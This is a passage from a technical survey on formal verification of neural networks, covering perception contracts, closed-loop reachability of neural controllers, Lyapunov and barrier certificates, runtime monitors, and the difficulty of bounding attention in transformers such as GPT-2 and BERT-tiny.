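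Specifications are safer when they come from a source that does not share the network's mistakes. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, which mines specifications from reference algorithms instead of the network. It is meant for networks in computer systems, where conventional algorithms already exist for tasks such as congestion control. The specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can compare them with what they know about the task. They can still inherit errors from the reference algorithms, and some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, have no reference algorithm to mine.

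### Contracts derived from the rest of the system

The surrounding system can also determine what a perception network has to get right. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels. An engineer can start from such a requirement and work backwards to the largest error the system tolerates. The result is a contract, a specification for one component that is enough, given the rest of the system, to ensure overall safety.

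The one-dimensional system from the discussion of guards illustrates the calculation. The state x must stay between −10 and 10, and a disturbance d moves it by up to 0.5 per step. The controller now has to rely on a perception network, whose estimate x + e contains an error e:

u = −0.1(x + e)

x′ = x + u + d = 0.9x − 0.1e + d

If |x| ≤ 10, then

|x′| ≤ 9 + 0.1|e| + 0.5,

which is at most 10 if |e| ≤ 5. The contract for the perception network is therefore that its estimate is never wrong by more than 5. Any network that meets the contract keeps the system safe, whatever its architecture or training.

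The contract depends on how strict the safety requirement is. To keep |x| ≤ r, the same calculation gives |e| ≤ r − 5. If r = 8, the error can be at most 3, and if r = 5, it must be zero.

A single bound on the error is stricter than necessary, because an error matters less in the middle of the range. The next state is certain to be safe exactly when x + u lies between −9.5 and 9.5, which gives

9x − 95 ≤ e ≤ 9x + 95.

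At x = 0, the estimate may be wrong by 95 in either direction. At x = 10, it may be up to 5 too low but as much as 185 too high, since an overestimate only makes the controller steer back harder. This is the weakest possible contract, because if a network violates it at any safe state, some disturbance can push the system out of its limits. An engineer could use the contract to collect more training images near the edges and to penalise the dangerous kind of error more heavily.

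In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this kind of derivation. They analysed an autonomous aircraft system without its perception network and computed the weakest assumption on the network's outputs that makes the system safe. Engineers can also use the assumption as a monitor during operation. In the same year, Astorga and colleagues introduced perception contracts, which describe the errors an estimate can contain without violating a given invariant. They synthesised the contracts from a finite set of images and tried the method on a lane-keeping vehicle and a robot that follows rows of crops.

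Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, work through a derivation for a network that steers a car in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres on either side of the centre line. The sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step. The network receives the current reading c and the previous reading p, and returns a change v in the car's sideways speed. If the readings were exact and the wind steady, the next position would be

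2c − p + v.

Sensor errors can add 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind can add 1. The car therefore stays on the road if the network satisfies

|2c − p + v| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, because 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that this property keeps the car on the road for any number of steps. They then wrote it in Vehicle, a specification language that puts Cordeiro and colleagues' proposal into practice. The network works with readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the limit of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625 in the verifier's query. Vehicle's compiler does this conversion and produces a loss function for training, so the engineer writes the property only once, in metres.

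This completes the specification for the crosswind car, because the network's inputs are two readings that the precondition can limit directly. The specification is still incomplete for a network that estimates position from camera images. Its postcondition is now exact, |e| ≤ 5, but its precondition has to cover every image that the camera could take at a given position, and nobody can express that in pixels either. Engineers can collect images at known positions and measure the errors, which gives statistical evidence for the contract instead of a proof. Zheng and colleagues suggest contracts that state the conditions under which the network should work, such as sensor quality and weather. These contracts could also bound the error probabilistically, using conformal prediction to compute bounds that vary with the state.

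### Drafts by language models

Writing these contracts takes a lot of expert time, and Zheng and colleagues propose that language models do part of the work. A model could extract requirements from documents, translate them into formal conditions and identify missing assumptions. Because the drafts may be wrong, they want engineers to check each one for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, agreement with the system's observed behaviour and a traceable link to an original requirement. Their paper is a research agenda, so it includes no measurements of how often the drafts are right or how many errors the checks would catch.

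The one-dimensional system suggests which errors would be easy to catch. Suppose a model drafts the contract |e| ≤ 50 instead of |e| ≤ 5. The draft has valid syntax and a perception network could satisfy it, but the safety proof fails, because the state could reach 9 + 5 + 0.5 = 14.5 in one step. Now suppose the model misreads the safety requirement and writes |x| ≤ 100 instead of |x| ≤ 10. The derived contract becomes |e| ≤ 95, the proof succeeds, and the system can drive far outside its real limits. Only someone who compares the formal requirement with the original one would notice the error.

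## Whether safety of the component means safety of the system

Most of the proofs described so far concern a single call to a network. A controller makes thousands of calls, and each action changes the state in which the network acts next. The one-dimensional system from the discussion of guards shows how little a bound on one call can imply. Its state moves by

x′ = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5.

The state x starts between −3 and 3 and is safe while |x| ≤ 10. Suppose a verifier proves that the network's action u always lies between −0.6 and 0.6. A single step then moves the state by at most 1.1. But the network could push in the same direction at every step, and after seven steps the state could reach 10.7.

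An open-loop analysis covers the network alone, while a closed-loop analysis also covers its environment. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives an example from collision avoidance where the difference matters. The system has told a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network then advises a descent at that rate. Six seconds later, the pilot's aircraft nearly collides with another. A proof of local robustness would not rule this out, because the network could give the same bad advice at every nearby input.

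### Following the state step by step

Closed-loop reachability extends abstract interpretation from the network to the whole loop:

1. Enclose all the states the system can be in.
2. Bound the network's action over that enclosure.
3. Push the states and actions through the equations of motion to get an enclosure of all possible next states.
4. Check that this enclosure contains no unsafe state, and repeat.

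If every step is sound, the enclosures contain every state the system can reach. A physical system also moves between calls to the network, so *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's output with CROWN and computing a flowpipe, which encloses all the states the system passes through while the action stays constant.

The enclosures tend to grow. Suppose the network computes u = −0.1x exactly, and intervals enclose the states by |x| ≤ r. The action then lies between −0.1r and 0.1r. If the analysis forgets that the action depends on the state, the next radius is

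r + 0.1r + 0.5 = 1.1r + 0.5.

Starting from r = 3, the enclosure exceeds 10 at the seventh step. An analysis that keeps the relation between u and x gives 0.9r + 0.5 instead, and its enclosure never exceeds 5.

Linear bounds keep most of this relation but add some error. If that error is c·r, the next radius is (0.9 + c)r + 0.5. The enclosures stay within 10 forever if c is at most 0.05, and they grow without limit if c is 0.1 or more. A small loss of precision in each call can therefore make a long proof fail, even for a controller that always steers towards safety.

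One remedy is to analyse several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) contrasts concrete reachability, which encloses the states after every step, with symbolic reachability, which keeps the equations for k steps and encloses only the result. The symbolic version loses less precision, but each problem contains k copies of the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the complexity of exact sets grows with the total number of unstable ReLUs over all steps. Its method limits this growth by replacing some exact ReLUs with looser enclosures.

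The equations of motion introduce errors too. Most tools replace a nonlinear function with a Taylor polynomial, which is very accurate near one point, and add a bound on the remaining error. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how badly this can work on a wide enclosure, using the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The Taylor polynomial around zero starts 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴, and at x = 1 its tenth-degree term alone is almost −10 million, although the function is 1/26. The resulting enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. In closed-loop tests, switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" answers into proofs. The switch makes no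 difference when the equations of motion are already polynomials.

### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without a ranking, tests such tools every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for neural controllers. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and some have several instances with different controllers or starting states.

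CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach between them proved 14 of the 23 instances and found violations in seven. The table gives their running times for some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
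| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s | Smaller starting set only | No proof | Not reported |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No proof | Not reported | Smaller starting set only |

Splitting the set of starting states often made a proof possible. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 pieces. It needed 640 for the ordinary navigation controller but only 25 for the one trained on sets of states. As with classifiers, the way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify.

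The pole on a cart and the spacecraft remain unsolved on their full starting sets. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof must cover 500 calls. CORA's proof succeeded only when the four starting ranges were each reduced to 40% of their width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. For the spacecraft, CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", although simulated runs look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the docking target.

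No proof for a full set of starting states covers more than 50 calls to the network or 20 seconds of motion. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch argues that guarantees lasting seconds cannot support conclusions about a flight of several hours.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

An inductive invariant avoids long unrolling because one step is enough to check it. For a neural controller, engineers can get one from a Lyapunov function V, which resembles the energy of a system losing energy to friction. V is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere, and every step must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the condition is

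V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

The states with V(x) < ρ then form an invariant, and the system converges to the target from any of them.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to put this to a verifier that accepts only boxes of inputs. Requiring V to fall everywhere in a box B would be too strict, since it may rise near the corners. The query therefore has an alternative for states outside the invariant. For every x in B,

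V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The second part also ensures that the system cannot leave the box and enter a region where nothing has been proved. The verifier treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one large function and splits B until it reaches an answer.

A disturbance d can prevent V from falling near the target, so Li and colleagues allow it to rise by an amount ψ(d). The invariant survives if the largest such rise, divided by κ, is at most ρ. In the one-dimensional system with u = −0.1x, take V = x². Then

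(0.9x + d)² ≤ 0.9x² + 10d²,

so κ is 0.1 and the rise is at most 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The condition becomes ρ ≥ 25, which gives the same smallest invariant as before, |x| ≤ 5.

Barrier functions prove safety without requiring convergence. A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and its rate of change must be at least −αh(x) for some positive α. At the boundary, h is zero, so it cannot decrease.

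α,β-CROWN can now answer such queries for small systems, and in 2026 it settled all 80 instances of the quadrotor stability benchmark. In the 2025 version that Kaulen and colleagues describe, each instance covers a random ring of states between two values of V, so a single proof covers only part of the region. Someone also has to find V in the first place, usually by training it together with the controller, and this becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

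### Dividing the task into modes

A long task may also consist of short pieces that repeat. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, use this to verify a simulated racing car that must not hit the walls of its track. They build tracks from five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each kind has its own controller, an entry region and an exit region. The proof has two parts:

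- From anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a limited time and without a crash.
- The exit region of every kind of segment leads safely into the entry region of every kind that could follow.

Closed-loop reachability handles the first part, but only over one segment. The second part makes the entry and exit regions an invariant from segment to segment, instead of from step to step. The same proof covers all 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences of 20 segments.

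The car is not told which segment comes next, so another network predicts it from 1,081 laser distance readings of the track and selects the controller. This prediction can be wrong, since a sharp turn may look like a straight until the corner comes within range. Ivanov and colleagues therefore verify the whole controller, including what happens after a wrong prediction.

An algorithm synthesises the entry and exit regions. It simulates the car, records which states lead to a crash and which states follow from others, and searches for boxes consistent with these examples. A verifier then checks the boxes. However, the approach depends on dividing the task into suitable pieces, and many tasks are harder to divide than a racetrack.

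### Turning a system proof into a query about the network

Teuber and colleagues start with a proof about the physical system that does not involve the network. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix decisions with differential equations. An engineer first writes a control envelope, which specifies the actions allowed in each state. For cruise control, the car may always brake fully, and it may accelerate if enough distance remains. A theorem prover then uses an invariant to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time.

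An existing method called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about states and actions. The remaining query concerns only one call to the network f:

for every state x in the invariant, the envelope allows f(x).

In the one-dimensional system, the invariant is |x| ≤ 10 and the envelope allows any action u with |x + u| ≤ 9.5. The verifier checks once whether the network's action f(x) satisfies |x + f(x)| ≤ 9.5 for every x from −10 to 10. A guard makes the same comparison at every step while the system runs, so a network that passes verification would never trigger it.

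Physical systems usually lead to nonlinear queries. Braking distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear queries, so Teuber and colleagues' procedure, Mosaic, encloses the nonlinear conditions between linear ones and calls an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network is affine and checks the original condition there exactly. It also avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In the collision-avoidance study, a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, compared with Mosaic's 19,000.

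That study covered eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each has 270 ReLUs and handles a different previous advisory. For an intruder in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the networks safe, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Listing all their unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, and one network had 49,428 such regions. Engineers can use these regions for retraining or to decide where a guard should take over.

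The two proofs hold over unlimited time and cover relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet. But they exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, so they do not show that the network warns the pilot whenever it should. For intruders that climb or descend, Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

Like guards, all these methods assume that the equations of motion and the stated limits on disturbances describe the real system. ARCH-COMP shows that the result can depend on details of the model. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the system meets the specification. immrax, which models a controller that reacts continuously, found a violation with the same network.

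The competition's collision-avoidance benchmark also needs a model of the pilot, who can choose how hard to accelerate after each advisory. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer. The original specification covers every choice, so the proof for the middle acceleration does not show that the system meets it.

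Engineers usually allow for such uncertainty by widening the disturbance bound. In the one-dimensional system, suppose the real disturbance can reach 0.6 instead of the assumed 0.5. The backup program u = −0.1x still keeps the state within 10, since 9 + 0.6 = 9.6, and would do so for any disturbance up to 1. But the envelope and the most permissive guard accept every action with |x + u| ≤ 9.5, including those that leave no margin for a larger disturbance, so the next state could be 10.1.

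Testing can miss disturbances that matter. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated airship under random wind, and it performed very well on average. Verification then showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

Simplifying the equations for analysis adds an error that a method can often bound. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) treats the error of a linearised model as a disturbance, and its guarantee holds if the bounds contain that error. Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a discrete-time version of the system. They don't account for the difference from continuous motion, though existing methods could bound it.

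The error of a learned model is harder to bound. The quadrotor model in the 2025 stability benchmark is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations. This makes verification easier, but the proof covers only the network. If a learned model of the one-dimensional system were wrong by at most 0.3 at every step, the total disturbance would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the smallest invariant under the backup program would grow from |x| ≤ 5 to |x| ≤ 8. The bound of 0.3 has to hold in every state, but measurements at sampled states support it only statistically.

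Sensor errors draw on the same margin. With an error e in the measured state, the backup program keeps the system within 10 if

0.1|e| + |d| ≤ 1.

A disturbance of up to 0.5 allows a sensor error of 5, as in the perception contract derived earlier, but a disturbance of 0.8 allows an error of only 2. An engineer who checks each limit separately could miss that the combination is unsafe.

The deployed network may differ from the one in the proof, because engineers often round its weights to save memory. Tumlin and colleagues account for this rounding by giving each weight a range. For a digit classifier with one layer rounded to 8 bits, their tool proved that the answer was unchanged on 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

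### Runtime checks and what survives a wrong model

Some modelling errors can be detected while the system runs. Mitsch describes how ModelPlex can be used to derive monitors that compare the system's behaviour with the model in the proof and switch to a fallback controller when the two disagree. In the one-dimensional system, the monitor would compute x′ − x − u after each step and raise an alarm if the result lay outside [−0.5, 0.5].

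Such an alarm comes only after the unexpected movement. If a gust of 2 arrives when x + u = 9.5, the state jumps to 11.5 and the alarm is too late. A guard with the smaller invariant |x| ≤ 8 would have kept x + u at or below 7.5, so the same gust would take the state only to 9.5. The backup program could then bring it back, provided the next disturbance is no more than 1.45. Monitoring therefore works best with a margin, and the fallback has to be safe under conditions that the original model did not include. Mitsch lists detecting a loss of safety margin between simulation and real operation as an open challenge.

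A proof about the network alone remains valid even if the model of the environment is wrong. If a verifier has shown that |x + f(x)| ≤ 9.5 for all |x| ≤ 10, this holds whatever the wind. A wrong model can invalidate only the conclusion that the system is safe, and engineers can then repeat the physical proof with a larger disturbance and run the verifier on the new query. Ivanov and colleagues' decomposition allows a similar repair. A new kind of bend needs its own proof and new checks of its connections, and the mode predictor has to be verified again with the new bend included.

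The guarantees from closed-loop enclosures, Lyapunov functions and guards no longer hold once the real system moves outside the modelled behaviour, unless the proof's margin covers the difference. Statistical evidence does not depend on the model's equations if the trials come from real operation under the same conditions, but trials in a simulator still do. Zhu and colleagues' simulations, for example, could not have revealed an error in the equations, because the proofs and the simulations used the same ones.

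## Whether proofs reach transformers and language models

The neural controllers in the closed-loop proofs have at most a thousand neurons. Language models and many of the models that now steer robots are transformers, networks with millions to billions of parameters. (These are unrelated to abstract transformers, the rules that carry an enclosure through an operation.) Scepter has bounded a convolutional network with more than 13 million neurons, so size is only part of the difficulty of verifying transformers. They also contain attention, which is much harder to bound than a ReLU layer.

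A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention head updates each token with information from the others. It multiplies every token's numbers by trained matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For a token with query q, it then computes

sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sₗ)

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ

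where d is the length of q and both sums run over the tokens. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores sⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1.

### Products of two uncertain quantities

In a ReLU network, every multiplication combines an uncertain value with a fixed weight. In an attention head, the input affects both q and kⱼ, so each score is a sum of products of two uncertain quantities. The head then multiplies the attention weights by the values, which are both uncertain too.

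The product x(1 − x), with x between 0 and 1, shows the difficulty. Intervals put both factors in [0, 1] and therefore the product in [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25], because one factor shrinks as the other grows. Zonotopes and linear bounds preserve such relations exactly for sums, but not for products. With x = ½ + ½ε, the product is

(½ + ½ε)(½ − ½ε) = ¼ − ¼ε²,

and an ordinary zonotope has no place for ε². Polynomial zonotopes keep such terms. Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, they give the exact range here.

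Linear bounds enclose a product between planes. If q lies in [q_L, q_U] and k in [k_L, k_U], two planes bound the product from above:

qk ≤ k_U q + q_L k − q_L k_U

qk ≤ k_L q + q_U k − q_U k_L

For x(1 − x), the first plane is x and the second is 1 − x. Each can reach 1, so either one alone gives no better bound than intervals do. The smaller of the two never exceeds ½, but an analysis that kept both planes for every product would have to track an exponentially growing number of bounds.

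Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the planes with a ReLU. In the example,

min(x, 1 − x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

Since ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most x − α(2x − 1). Setting α to 0 or 1 recovers one of the original planes, while α = ½ gives an upper bound of ½ for every x. A program can search for α by gradient steps, as α,β-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

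Splitting the range of x at ½ removes the rest of the excess. The second plane becomes exactly ¼ when x is at most ½, and the first does when x is at least ½. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN includes a component called GenBaB that extends branch and bound to operations other than ReLU. But each attention score in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is a sum of 64 products, so a verifier might have to split a very large number of products.

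*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard to certify because it multiplies queries by keys, not because of the softmax, which researchers often blame. If the query is fixed, each score is linear in its key, and an algorithm can compute a head's exact worst case in polynomial time when the keys vary within boxes. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Even approximating the worst case is intractable once the perturbation can move the scores by a constant amount.

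### Softmax, normalisation and depth

The softmax still loosens the bounds if an analysis treats its weights separately. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, and every score lies between 0 and log 2. Each exponential then lies between 1 and 2, and each weight between 0.2 and 0.5. Bounding each term separately gives an output of at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 lowers the bound to 1.3, from weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. No scores in the allowed range produce these weights, and the true maximum is 1.25, when the third token has the highest possible score and the other two have the lowest.

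*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the maximum always has this form. After sorting the tokens by value, a verifier only has to try each cut-off between tokens set to their lowest possible score and tokens set to their highest. No sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any further improvement has to use relations among the scores, or between scores and values.

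Ataei's method uses such relations to bound the scores, weights and values of a head together, and its error shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation. On all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. Each bound covers only one head under perturbations of its inputs, not the layers before or after.

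Transformers also normalise each token's numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The division is another nonlinear operation on uncertain quantities, but it also limits how far errors can grow. None of the d normalised numbers can exceed √(d − 1) in size, which is about 27.7 for GPT-2's 768 numbers per token. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit, and the fact that softmax weights sum to 1, into a polynomial zonotope. On a tiny two-layer transformer, the two constraints reduced the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 7.6 for a perturbation of 0.1.

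A limit of this kind can keep bounds finite after they have stopped being informative. On a transformer with 265,000 parameters, the bounds were 233 wide for a perturbation of 0.01 and 234 wide for a perturbation of 0.1, so they gave little information about the perturbation's effect.

The losses grow with depth because the error from one layer enters both factors of the products in the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a four-layer transformer with only eight numbers per token, checking whether a head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token. When they carried the enclosure through layer by layer, they could certify this property for 12.5% of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth. Attacks failed to break it in 95% of cases in the third layer and 80% in the fourth, so most of the missing proofs were probably due to the analysis being too imprecise.

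### Verifiers built for attention

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a tool with the best-known abstract domain for attention. Ordinary noise symbols vary independently, so they describe boxes. DeepT adds symbols with a joint limit, for example that their squares sum to at most 1, which describes a ball. This matters in high dimensions, where a box fits a ball loosely. In 100 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius 1 has corners at distance 10 from its center. DeepT also has its own rules for dot products and the softmax. On average, it certified radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

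Later work has mostly improved the bounds on products or restricted the architecture. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for the products in attention. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) deals with transformers in which each token receives information only from earlier ones, as in GPT-2. With a single layer, such a model is equivalent to a two-layer recurrent network, which processes tokens in order. This equivalence lets an analysis cover perturbations that the user defines with a program, but it holds only for one-layer models.

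Liu and colleagues tested their combined planes on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. For each model, they ran 140 tasks in which the verifier searches for the largest perturbation of selected word embeddings that provably leaves the classification unchanged. On most of the 1,400 tasks, the new method certified larger perturbations than an earlier linear-bound verifier, but it took longer to run.

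The transformers in the annual verification competition are smaller still. Its vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. VGG-16, the largest convolutional network in the same competition, has about 1,800 times as many.

### BERT-tiny and GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues report certificates for much larger language models. BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters and two layers, is used here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 50,257. The perturbation may change every number in every embedding by up to the stated amount. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which attacks found no violation, which is an upper limit on the share any sound method could certify.

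| Model and property | Change | Certified | Attacks failed | Basis of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention in the first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | Derived |
| GPT-2, attention in the second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | Sampled |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in the second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | Sampled |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | Sampled |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% | Sampled |
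| GPT-2, next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | Sampled |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | Sampled |

The last column matters most, because the sampled bounds are not sound. To avoid the build-up of error from layer to layer, Zhang and colleagues approximate all the layers at once by a linear function around the original input x₀:

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + R

The matrix J contains the sensitivities of the outputs to each input at x₀. The first two terms are easy to bound. The remainder R depends on how much the sensitivities change elsewhere in the region. If gᵢ(z) is the list of sensitivities of output i at a point z, and no input changes by more than ε, then

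|Rᵢ| ≤ ε · max ‖gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(x₀)‖₁,

where the maximum is over the whole region. Nobody knows how to compute a tight bound on this maximum for a deep transformer. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the change at 30 sampled points, take the largest value and add a safety factor of 1.5. For GPT-2's next token, they compare the 20 likeliest tokens directly and rule out the other 50,237 with a second estimate, which uses 20 samples and a factor of 2.

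A safety factor cannot correct for behaviour that the samples miss. In the two-input network with the added term 100 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99), for example, the term's sensitivities are zero outside a tiny corner of the square, so if no sample lands in that corner, doubling the sampled values still gives zero. Sampling the corners would find the spike in two dimensions, but an input of eight GPT-2 tokens has 6,144 numbers, so its region has 2⁶¹⁴⁴ corners.

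This failure occurred when Zhang and colleagues used a factor of 1.5 for GPT-2's next token, and attacks changed the prediction on two inputs they had certified. Raising the factor to 2 eliminated both errors and lowered the certified share at 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Attacks then contradicted none of the certificates in 450 tests on the two models. But they chose the new factor to fix errors on these GPT-2 inputs, so the tests are not independent evidence that it is large enough.

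Their results for the four-layer transformer also appear inconsistent. In its last layer, with a perturbation of 0.005, they certified 85% of 40 cases, but attacks failed in only 80%. If both figures refer to the same cases, at least two certificates are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe all their certificates as sound, on the grounds that a formula gives a proven bound on R and the sampled estimate never exceeded 1.33% of that bound. This comparison does not support the claim, because a sound estimate has to be larger than the true remainder, and an estimate far below a known upper bound may still be too small. The end-to-end figures for GPT-2 are therefore a kind of statistical evidence, without the stated confidence level that conformal prediction would give.

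The first-layer results do not rely on the sampled remainder. Zhang and colleagues used them to re-examine two GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. At a perturbation of 0.0005, they proved that one head kept its largest weight on the same token in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one of them.

A sound method has also produced end-to-end proofs at the scale of BERT-tiny. Zhang and colleagues ran α-CROWN for comparison, after replacing an activation function it did not support. The replacement lowered the model's accuracy on the test sentences from 100% to 90%. α-CROWN proved the classification robust for eight of ten sentences at a perturbation of 0.002 and for nine at the smaller perturbations, in about 11 seconds each. The sample is small, but these results are proofs, whereas the 95% in the table is an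 estimate.

### What a ball around an embedding covers

A small change to an embedding usually gives a vector that corresponds to no text, whereas a small change to a pixel still gives an image, because a language model has a finite vocabulary with one embedding per token. Zhang and colleagues calculate that perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. At these sizes, the region around a sentence contains no other sentence. A proof over this region could still protect against small numerical errors in the embeddings, but it does not cover changing even one word.

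To cover synonyms, an analyst can enclose the embeddings of each word in a sentence and its alternatives in a convex shape. Together, these shapes form a region that contains every combination of substitutions, which is almost 10 million sentences for ten words with four synonyms each. DeepT certified sentence classifiers against such substitutions. The region also contains points between word embeddings that no user can type, and a violation at one of these points prevents a proof even if every real sentence is safe. Ataei's theory avoids these points for a single attention head, where an algorithm can compute the exact worst case over listed substitutions.

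Paraphrases are harder to describe because they can add, remove or reorder words, so tokens no longer correspond one to one. Zhang and colleagues built a region from five paraphrases of equal length. It extended up to 3,500 times as far as the small ball, and in one of BERT-tiny's first-layer heads, they certified that 43% to 57% of tokens kept the same strongest attention target. The region covers those five sentences and their blends, but a sixth paraphrase could lie outside it.

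The property may also be false. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words in sentences with synonyms from a dictionary database, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases. No sound verifier could prove those predictions stable. Some of the changes may be right, since dictionary synonyms do not always fit the context. An exact requirement would have to specify which paraphrases preserve meaning, and nobody has a formal definition of when a paraphrase does.

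Long answers are also harder to prove stable, because a language model generates one token at a time, appending each to the input before running again. If the model always picks the most likely token, an analyst can prove a whole answer stable by proving each token stable. If each proof succeeded independently with probability 92%, GPT-2's rate at 0.001, all the proofs would succeed 19% of the time for a 20-token answer and about 0.02% of the time for a 100-token answer. Most chat systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

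### Whether end-to-end bounds can become useful

Researchers disagree about whether these limits are temporary. Optimists expect tighter domains, faster hardware and more suitable models to close the gap. Ataei's results support the case for tighter domains. There was previously no way to tell whether a weak bound came from a fragile model or a loose analysis, and his theory identifies how much of the looseness comes from treating operations one at a time. On hardware, Scepter's results on convolutional networks suggest that better implementations can extend an existing analysis considerably.

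Training may matter more than either. Ladner and Althoff studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce a language model's internal activations using a few units with readable labels. They bounded the reproduction error for GPT-2 over regions built from reworded sentences. Training on enclosures, as in certified training, lowered the bound by about 90% in the layer they retrained.

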